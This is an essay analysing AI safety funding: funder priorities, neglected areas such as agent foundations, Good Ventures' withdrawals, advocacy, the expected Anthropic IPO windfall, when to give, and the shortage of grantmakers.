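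Chen agreed that this was a real concern and used two hypothetical sets of 100 projects to show when it matters. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so the total is 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each but three do 1,000 units of harm each, so the total is −1,000. He thought the real distribution looked more like the first.

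How much careful screening helps depends on who is right about this. Suppose a stricter check would stop half the harm but also a quarter of the good. It would lower the first total from 600 to 550 but raise the second from −1,000 to 0. Nobody has enough data on past grants to tell which example is more realistic, and a funder that doesn't track its failures won't notice if some of them did damage.

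AI safety research can also make AI more capable. This was one of Manifund's objections to the Epoch AI grant, because developers can use a good benchmark to train stronger models. Timaeus's founders acknowledged a similar risk in their first proposal and planned a confidential assessment of it. The LTFF said it would refuse any project it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had.

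Harmful projects are harder to keep from being funded when a field has many independent funders, because a project needs only one of them to say yes. If ten regrantors each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. The same independence helps an unusual but good project find the one supporter it needs. A regrantor can keep most of that benefit by weighing other funders' doubts about a project's quality as opinions, but stopping to investigate when they warn of harm.

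## How funders' priorities leave research areas neglected

An unusual project needs only one supporter, but it will struggle to find one if hardly anyone funds its area. Kidd gave to PIBBSS in 2024 partly because he thought large funders had been moving away from interpretability and agent foundations. Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, reasoning and agency are, meant to help make advanced AI safe.

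### Neglected, small and abandoned areas

A research area is neglected when it receives little money relative to the good projects available in it, so a small area is not necessarily neglected. If only five people can usefully work on a problem and they already have the $500,000 a year they need, more money will achieve little. An area that receives $50 million can still be neglected if another $30 million worth of excellent projects goes unfunded.

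Donors often assume that the next dollar does less good in proportion to the money an area already has:

Value of the next dollar = k / M

M is the area's yearly funding, and k reflects how important the problem is and how much progress people can make on it. The rule follows if each doubling of an area's funding adds the same amount of good. If M falls by 80% and k stays the same, the next dollar does five times as much good as before.

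In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens (2025) compares AI safety with work on making AI good for animals. He supposes that even an AI that does what people want has a 20% chance of being bad for animals. Work on that problem gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so an extra dollar might do more good there. He still planned to give to AI safety because the projects he liked best in that field were also short of money.

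The rule is only a starting point, because it makes an area with no money look infinitely valuable even if nobody can work on it. It can also mislead a donor about an area that funders dropped for a good reason. Suppose an area receives $10 million a year and k is 100, so the next dollar is worth 10 units per $1 million. Researchers then discover that their main approach cannot work, which lowers k to 10, and funders cut the area to $2 million. The next dollar is now worth 5 units per $1 million, half as much as before, even though the area has lost 80% of its money.

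### When the largest funder changes its mind

Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the field's funding in 2026, and its share of a single research area can be even higher.

By the formula for displacement, a main funder's departure from an area can greatly change the value of a gift, even to an established organisation. Suppose the next dollar to a well-known theory group does 1.0 units of good, and 80% of any gift displaces money from the main funder, which then does 0.3 units of good per dollar elsewhere. A gift is then worth 0.44 units per dollar. If the main funder leaves, the group has to dismiss researchers it would have kept, so its next dollar might do 1.5 units of good. If only 20% of a gift now displaces other money, the gift is worth 1.26 units per dollar, almost three times as much. The group's past budget and record are the same in both cases, so a donor who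 looked only at those would miss the change.

When a funder leaves an area, the damage can spread beyond its own grants. Every group in the area starts looking for money at the same time, usually from the same few donors, some of whom may take the departure as a sign that the work is poor. Researchers may also switch to subjects that are easier to fund, as Kidd feared PIBBSS was doing. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, acknowledged in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

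### Were large funders leaving agent foundations and interpretability?

Open Philanthropy's grant database gives Kidd's claim some support. With two months of 2024 left, it listed $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year. About 68% of this went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. Funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million.

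The real fall was probably smaller, because Open Philanthropy had not yet published all the grants it had approved, and much of its funding for training researchers came from a separate budget. These percentages also depend on sorting grants mostly by title. They combine interpretability with several other kinds of research, so they are weak evidence about agent foundations.

Many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker defended them by arguing that clear evidence of what AI can do might persuade people to put more effort into safeguards. The yearly survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that more than 100 people worked full-time on evaluations. It described evaluations as a way to gauge risk, which would not in itself help with any of the classic problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals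 people intend).

Within months of Kidd's grant, Open Philanthropy was offering money for interpretability. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical research, seven of which concerned model transparency, which is largely interpretability. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in practical uses, because it had seen few cases where interpretability worked better than methods that don't use a model's internals.

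Open Philanthropy was much less enthusiastic about agent foundations. In its guide to the call, Open Philanthropy (2025) said it might fund research into the nature of agency but would set a high bar, because the subject had long attracted more interest than its chances of progress seemed to justify. Open Philanthropy also thought it might lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal. It advised applicants who were considering another topic to choose that instead.

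Open Philanthropy still wanted theoretical work on how neural networks learn and why they behave well or badly in new situations, as long as researchers checked their ideas against real networks. It cited work by Hoogland, of Timaeus, as an example. It acknowledged that its list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was more willing to fund agent foundations. The table shows how much it recommended in 2025 for researchers and groups in the area, and how much of that it had already paid in quick speculation grants.

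| Recipient | Recommended | Already paid |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | $244,000 | $20,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | $50,000 |

These recommendations come to $1.67 million, or about 5% of everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. None of the money depended on a matching pledge. Support was fairly broad, with $634,000 from the main track and $691,000 from the freedom track. PIBBSS and MIRI, by contrast, relied almost entirely on the freedom track. But two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which started much of this research, so a different panel might have been less generous.

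SFF's recommendation for MIRI does not belong in this total. MIRI now concentrates on warning the public and policymakers about AI, so it no longer spends most of its budget on theory.

Kidd was broadly right about agent foundations, since the largest funder doubted the subject and a smaller one funded much of the research. His claim about interpretability may have been fair in 2024, but it was out of date by early 2025.

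### Resolution and the return of theory

Coefficient made a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution, which Timaeus joined in 2026. That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024.

Resolution wants better reasons to expect that an AI system which behaves well in tests will also behave well when people rely on it for long, important tasks. It is pursuing this in two main ways:

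- **Understanding how neural networks learn.** This continues Timaeus's research, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory. It might show developers when to intervene in training.
- **Proving that a training method is safe under stated assumptions.** In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue and a human judges. Researchers would try to prove that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Resolution does not expect to prove this for real neural networks, but hopes to bring real training closer to the conditions in the proof.

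Resolution thinks each approach can fill gaps in the other. For example, a proof might show that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof is no use if training never leads the AI systems to adopt that strategy. Learning theory could help researchers find out whether training would do so.

Resolution plans to have AI do much of the research. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer, because a proof and an experiment can each expose mistakes that the other misses. They wanted one large organisation because it could share ideas and security costs, and because no large alignment group focused on theory. They are not confident that any single approach will work, or that automated research will arrive in time.

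Coefficient Giving has explained the grant only briefly. It says it wants to make large bets from the start on new organisations it is highly confident in, and that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. According to Resolution, the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

This was probably a smaller change of mind than it looks. In 2025 Open Philanthropy already wanted theory that applied to real neural networks, and asked people with ambitious new ideas for a strong research record. Resolution offered both. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet had left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. AI had also become much better at mathematics since 2025, which made rapid progress on theory more plausible.

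Other funding has gone in the same direction. Tsimerman's institute, which Coefficient also supports, encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the project, partly to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the big AI companies.

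Theory as a whole is therefore no longer short of money, and neither is interpretability, which the AI companies also study themselves. Independent work on agent foundations is probably still short of money. Resolution lists agent foundations among its many interests, but what it studies will depend on which research directors it hires. In 2026 the theorists Abram Demski and Thane Ruthenis were both still looking for funding.

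The LTFF estimated in 2024 that $1 million would pay for about ten people for a year. At that rate, SFF's $1.67 million would support about 17 people in agent foundations for a year, while Resolution alone hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Resolution could also harm small theory groups by hiring their best people. It acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and says it does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. It intends to spend part of its grant on outside research and to recommend smaller groups to funders. A donor who wants to support theory may now do more good by paying to train new researchers than by adding to the salaries of established ones.

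### Good Ventures' withdrawals

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work, regardless of what the staff who investigated grants thought of them. It said these made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it had taken on too much, because each new subject took its leaders' time and energy. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and that it hoped other donors would take over some of it.

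A cut this small for Good Ventures could still remove most of a small field's funding. The foundation did not list the areas it was leaving, so other donors had to work out which they were from people who had lost grants. The areas included work on wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds.

Critics doubted that limited time was the real reason, and some suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna did not believe in the work or feared for their reputations. Moskovitz replied that he generally thought all of it was valuable, but that every cause took some of his energy, which he found harder to give when he lacked conviction. He would rather someone who felt strongly about insects took charge of funding work on them.

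Another critic pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism was about work Good Ventures was still funding. Habryka argued that the stranger projects had attracted donors such as Tallinn, so dropping them could cost the field far more than Good Ventures saved.

Habryka had a direct interest in this argument because he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, and seemed to rule out almost anything that involved building the "rationality community", a network of people interested in clear thinking who have long worried about AI.

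*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late 2024 fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, says the organisation's past funders were leaving for reasons mostly unrelated to cost-effectiveness. Lightcone then had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend around $3 million over the next year.

The record is more mixed than the appeal suggests. A grant page from Open Philanthropy (2023) lists $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years. Of this, $370,000 was an "exit grant" for its work outside LessWrong and some new projects, so Open Philanthropy was already ending part of its support before Good Ventures announced its withdrawals. Habryka has said Open Philanthropy's staff told him they were interested in funding only LessWrong. They may have thought the other work was weaker, in which case a donor should not attribute the whole loss to Moskovitz's reputation.

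In 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure spent $3.1 million more than it earned, and other donors gave it almost exactly that much. In December 2025 Habryka asked for about $2 million to get through 2026 in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, and expected Lightcone to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. An organisation that has lost its main funder may need rescuing every year, so a donor should also ask how it will raise the following year's budget.

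A lone researcher who loses a grant lacks the well-known website, thousands of loyal users and experienced fundraiser that Lightcone had. The LTFF had hoped to help such people. In 2024 it said it could step in when another funder left an area for reasons unrelated to expected impact, and that it worried less than most funders about bad publicity. The LTFF has since closed, and it is too early to tell whether its successor will step in this way.

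Good Ventures reversed part of its decision in October 2025, when it became willing to fund work on digital minds again and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects. Some of Moskovitz's money now also passes through Lightcone's own platform, Lightcone Commons.

### Political advocacy

Some of the limits on funding advocacy are legal. American charities with 501(c)(3) status can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. Groups with 501(c)(4) status can lobby freely, but their donors get no tax deduction. Private foundations face stricter rules than other charities and usually avoid paying for lobbying.

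Reputation matters as well. A foundation that pays for a campaign against AI companies, or appears to favour one party, may make enemies who attack its other work. Moskovitz has said that his political giving made him anxious about retaliation, though he thought the work was worth it. Good Ventures' caution therefore depended partly on how strongly it believed in a project.

Dickens considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. He wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone can show it is safe. He doubts this will happen, but thinks every other plan is worse. Others argue that safety research achieves little if companies can ignore it, and that only laws can make them use it.

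Supporters of this view often point to the gap in lobbying spending. The CAIS Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first nine months of the year. The gap shows that safety groups face powerful opponents, but it is poor evidence of neglect. Much of the $92 million paid for work on issues such as chip exports and data centres, and the comparison doesn't show how many good safety campaigns lacked money.

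SFF's grants suggest a smaller gap in advocacy funding. In 2025 it recommended $6.05 million for six groups that campaign, lobby or try to persuade officials: the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, Palisade Research, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project. That was more than three and a half times what it recommended for agent foundations. Coefficient has also supported some advocacy, including $3 million in 2024 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress.

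Small donors have a clear advantage where the law caps each person's gift, because a billionaire cannot fill the gap alone and a small gift therefore displaces very little other funding. Dickens spoke to someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation who thought its best opportunities depended on small donors because of such caps, even if the organisation had plenty of money overall.

Advocacy is at a disadvantage because gifts to 501(c)(4) groups aren't tax-deductible. An American donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs about $659,000. For the same cost, the donor could give $659,000 to a 501(c)(4) group. That group would need to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar as the charity to be the better choice.

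Advocacy also divides donors more than most research does. A donor who thinks a ban would be harmful should assign a negative value to campaigns for it, however little funding those campaigns have. Even donors who agree with the aim may find it hard to tell whether a campaign is working. Dickens says he is not qualified to evaluate policy organisations, but he does so because he trusts few other people to do it. He also worries that supporting the wrong politician could polarise the issue.

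### Why did the funder leave?

A donor considering stepping in should find out why the previous funder left. If the funder studied the work and found it poor, that is evidence against it. Most other reasons have more to do with the funder than with the quality of the work.

| Reason for leaving | Does it count against the work? | What a donor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The funder judged the work poor | Yes | What it found, and whether other experts agree |
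| Nobody on its staff could judge the work | No | Whether the donor knows someone who can |
| Its staff or leaders were short of time | No | Whether its own specialists wanted to continue |
| It feared for its reputation | Usually not | Whether the work could also damage the rest of the field |
| The law limited what it could fund | No | Whether the same rules apply to the donor |
| It had different values | No | Whether the donor shares those values |

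Suppose a donor thinks a research area has a 50% chance of being promising, and a funder would leave 80% of unpromising areas and 40% of promising ones, the latter for reasons such as staff time and reputation. If the donor learns only that the funder has left, the chance that the area is promising falls to one in three. If the donor learns that the funder left purely because of a legal limit, the chance should stay at 50%.

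Funders often have several reasons for neglecting a research area. Open Philanthropy was unenthusiastic about agent foundations partly because it doubted the work's progress and partly because, as it admitted, it might not be able to judge the work. The doubt about progress deserves some weight, particularly since Open Philanthropy had followed the field for years, but a donor with a trusted adviser in the subject has good reason to give it less.

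Public explanations of why a funder dropped a grantee can be incomplete. A foundation has little to gain from calling a former grantee's work poor, and the grantee has a strong reason to blame politics. The most useful evidence is what the funder's own specialists recommended before its leaders decided. Good Ventures said that it made its 2024 decision to stop funding some areas itself, and did not attribute it to Open Philanthropy's staff, so a donor could still ask the staff what they thought of a particular project.

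A private donor can safely ignore a project's reputational risk if the project would embarrass only a famous billionaire who funded it. The risk still matters if the project could discredit AI safety research in general, because that harm will be much the same whoever pays.

### Old news and crowded gaps

A claim that an area is neglected can go out of date quickly. A donor who relied in 2026 on what Kidd wrote about interpretability in 2024 would have missed both Open Philanthropy's call for proposals and the grant to Resolution. Funders publish many grants months after approving them, so even their latest records can make an area look less well funded than it is.

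Funding for advocacy changed just as fast. In late 2025 Dickens counted MIRI among the organisations that deserved more money, but two large gifts in early 2026 made its need much less urgent. Anthropic has since given $20 million to start a bipartisan advocacy group, and Coefficient has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. ControlAI, one of Dickens's favourites, at one point accepted only gifts of $100,000 or more. Advocacy may still need money, but a donor in late 2026 cannot rely on a list from 2025.

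Filling a funding gap can be worthwhile even if the gap soon closes. Eleos AI began its work on AI welfare while Good Ventures was refusing to fund research on digital minds. Donors who supported such work then may have kept researchers in the field until Good Ventures resumed funding it.

Donors can also overfill a gap if they all hear about it at once. Suppose a funder cuts an area from $2 million to $1 million a year, and 20 donors respond by giving $100,000 each. The area now has $3 million, more than it had before the cut. By the k / M rule, the last dollar they give does only a third as much good as the first, even though each donor may have been right about the gap when they read about it.

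A well-known gap can also stay unfilled, because every donor may assume that somebody else has already responded to it. A donor can avoid both mistakes by asking a few organisations in the area how much they have raised since the funder left and which other donors they are talking to.

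## Expected future money and the timing of gifts

New donors can also close a funding gap, and many people in AI safety expect some very rich donors to arrive soon. If they are right, established organisations will probably get the money they need whatever a small donor does. Large funders will already have funded their best options, so any money a small donor's gift saves them will do less good. Good new projects, and people who can recognise them, will be harder to find than money. This is a reason to start projects now, but it depends on the money arriving.

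### How much money might come

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised more than $100 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic repeated that its seven founders had each pledged 80% of their shares to charity and described the pledges as voluntary and revocable, as World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

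The founders' pledges were worth about $37.8 billion in March 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* They were worth $112 billion at November's offer price of $83 a share, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The other estimates in the table are from TechCrunch, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, and assume a share price of about $95.

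| Money | Estimate in November 2026 | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not settled |
| Staff pledges | About $23 billion | Causes that each employee chooses |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | About $53 billion | Added to employees' gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Increasing the benefits of AI for humanity |

Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give, and one for each share that newer employees give. About half the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. With 5,300 employees, that implies an average pledge of nearly $9 million, though early employees probably account for much of the total.

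In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff at roughly $370 billion. Charities will not receive all this at once. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains that if these donors gave away 10% a year, charities would get $37 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, says this rate could be far too high, because even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year.

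If 5% of the new giving went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.85 billion a year at Ransohoff's rate of giving, as much as Manifund expects it to receive in total in 2026. At a giving rate of 1.5%, it would gain about $280 million a year, or 15% of that total.

### Late, smaller or for other causes

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, but some money is already available. The founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, in the public offering, and in February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth.

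Donors can also delay by using a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. American law sets no minimum yearly payout for these accounts. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving worries about this less than Reich does, because he believes the accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the average could be that high even if some people leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime.

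The shares could also lose much of their value. The Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, partly because investors feared an AI bubble. TNW points out that a crash would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of AI just when the case for it grew stronger. AI safety had a similar shock when the FTX Future Fund collapsed, after some people had already left their jobs to start projects that depended on it.

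Other causes will compete for whatever does arrive. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism, but those organisations include charities for global health and animals. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank on poverty, argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively and lists ways to do so. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

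The new money may be spread unevenly even within AI safety. Some people in the field expect Anthropic's donors to favour technical research over campaigns against AI companies. Advocacy groups could then stay short of money while research groups have plenty.

### The case for giving early

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, argued for giving early. In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. He would give it all this year instead of half each year. The second $100,000 would increase funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year. By the k / M rule, it would do almost nine times as much good this year as next year.

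Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, take a long time to go public, or have employees who preferred other causes. When he wrote, a prediction market's median date for the listing was June 2027, and he had a valuation of $300 billion in mind. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at five times that valuation. It is still unclear which causes its employees will choose.

His example overstates how much an early gift helps a large charity. If its managers also expect $10 million next year, they can spend their reserves now and refill them later. A researcher with an idea and no savings cannot do that, so early money matters most to projects that have not started yet.

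Early grants can also create organisations for later donors to fund. Hazell (2026) gives MATS as an example in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Open Philanthropy first funded MATS in 2019, granting $250,000 to what was then a side project run by students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

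Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, chose one of its best results as an example, so MATS is weak evidence of how the average early grant turns out. But MATS took years to reach its present size, so an organisation that could use several million dollars well in 2029 may have to start soon.

Berger also thinks donors with cash should probably spend faster. He expects fewer urgent gaps once the new money arrives, and wants to use the time before then to build organisations that can handle it.

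### The same $50,000 now or in two years

Suppose a donor can either use $50,000 to start a project today or invest it at 5% a year and give about $55,000 in two years to an organisation of 40 people. Apollo Research launched with eight people in 2023 and has grown to around that size. One unit is the good that such an organisation does with its next $1,000, and B is the good that other funders would do with $1,000 elsewhere.

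For the later gift, suppose that 80% displaces other money. It is then worth 55 × (0.2 + 0.8 × B) units.

The new project has a 2% chance of becoming an equally good organisation of 40 people, and otherwise achieves nothing. Nobody else would start it. If it succeeds, later donors will pay its costs of $8 million a year, so the early donor should count only the good the project does beyond what that money would have done elsewhere. For one year at full size, that is 8,000 × (1 − B) units, and the early gift is worth 2% of this on average.

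| B | $50,000 now | $55,000 in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 20 |

The established organisation is the better choice if other funders still have excellent uses for their money. If they have run short of good projects, starting a new project is much better. A large inflow of money would lower B, which makes the early gift more valuable and the later one less valuable.

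The 2% chance of success is a guess. If B is 0.5, the early gift is better as long as that chance is above about 0.8%, but even 0.8% may be optimistic. Among the successes in Manifund's latest appeal, only Apollo is described as having around 40 people, and it already had other funders when Manifund's regrantors contributed. However, the example counts only one year of work at full size, and a successful organisation could last much longer.

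### The case for waiting

A donor who waits can see which projects succeeded and which research areas still look promising. This helps most if the donor knows little about AI safety now. But other donors will see the same results, so the most successful projects will probably have plenty of money by then.

The donor can also invest the money and give more later, as *Giving at death is more effective than giving during life* recommends. But investment returns are a weak reason to wait in a field that changes this fast. At 5% a year, money takes about 14 years to double, while Manifund expects AI safety funding to more than triple between 2025 and 2026.

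The possibility of a crash is a better reason to wait. Suppose that in two years the field will have three times as much money as now, or half as much if AI shares collapse. Under the k / M rule, a dollar given then would do a third as much good as one given today if funding triples, and twice as much if it halves. If the donor's money earns 5% a year in the meantime, waiting is better when the chance of a collapse is above about 34%.

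Waiting works only if the donor keeps the money out of AI shares. An Anthropic employee who waits without selling their shares would have the least to give when AI safety charities most needed money. That employee has a strong reason to sell or give early, even if another donor would do better to wait.

### Too few people to judge projects

Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If he is right, the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects in 2026 comes to between $31 million and $62 million per person.

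At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw his colleagues reject or delay proposals that might have met its standard, because they lacked the time to assess them. Coefficient's technical safety team roughly tripled its staff in 2025, and its grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million. By the team's account, the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. This suggests that too few staff, rather than too few good projects, had limited its grantmaking. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers.

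Some doubt that the new money will be hard to spend. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* points out that American giving grew by $30 billion in the last year. But donors who want better results than the average charity achieves still need someone to choose well where their money goes.

Without good advice, new donors may prefer organisations that are easy to check. Zvi expects them to give a lot to safe, easily explained choices and miss small or unusual ones. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* describes a WhatsApp group where someone asked for charities to recommend to Anthropic employees. Members overwhelmed this person with suggestions, many of which ignored the request. The post advises charities to become "legibly excellent" instead of sending cold emails. An organisation with published results can do this far more easily than a researcher with an untested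 idea, so the smallest projects could remain short of money even after a large inflow of donations.

### How grantmakers are preparing

The team behind grantmaking.ai is building a public database of AI safety projects. A project's page can show how much money the project has left, how much it wants to raise and where else it has applied. Experienced reviewers publish their favourites and explain their choices. A new donor could then look for projects that several trusted people recommend and that still need money.

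The platform's first $1 million round tested this system. If it went well, the team hoped to distribute about $1 million a month, which would still be less than 1% of the field's expected funding in 2026.

This method would be impractical for much larger sums. At the first round's average grant and acceptance rate, giving away $1 billion would mean assessing about 581,000 applications. At five hours each, that would take 1,450 people a full year. The team hopes AI can do much of the work of gathering information and sorting applications.

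Committee funds are already struggling with the number of applications. Zvi writes that SFF had so many in 2026 that its process "was clearly breaking down". Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their own areas, which should help.

Manifund wants some of the new donors to become grantmakers. People with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can join as self-funded regrantors. They choose the projects, and Manifund handles the agreements and payments. This is useful for money in donor-advised funds, most of which can support only established charities, not independent researchers. Manifund can also arrange investments and loans, such as a $400,000 loan from AISTOF to the research group Ink & Switch.

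Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and had expertise but little cash. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible while regrantors fund people they know well, but the advantage probably shrinks as their budgets grow. Regrantors who own shares in an AI company also have a conflict of interest when they judge groups that test or criticise it.

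Prizes would spare donors much of the work of judging applicants. In 1996 the organisers of the X Prize offered $10 million for a private spaceflight, and competing teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. But donors have to define success precisely in advance, which would be difficult in an area such as agent foundations. Donors also pay the prize only after the work is done, so a researcher without savings would still need a grant to begin.
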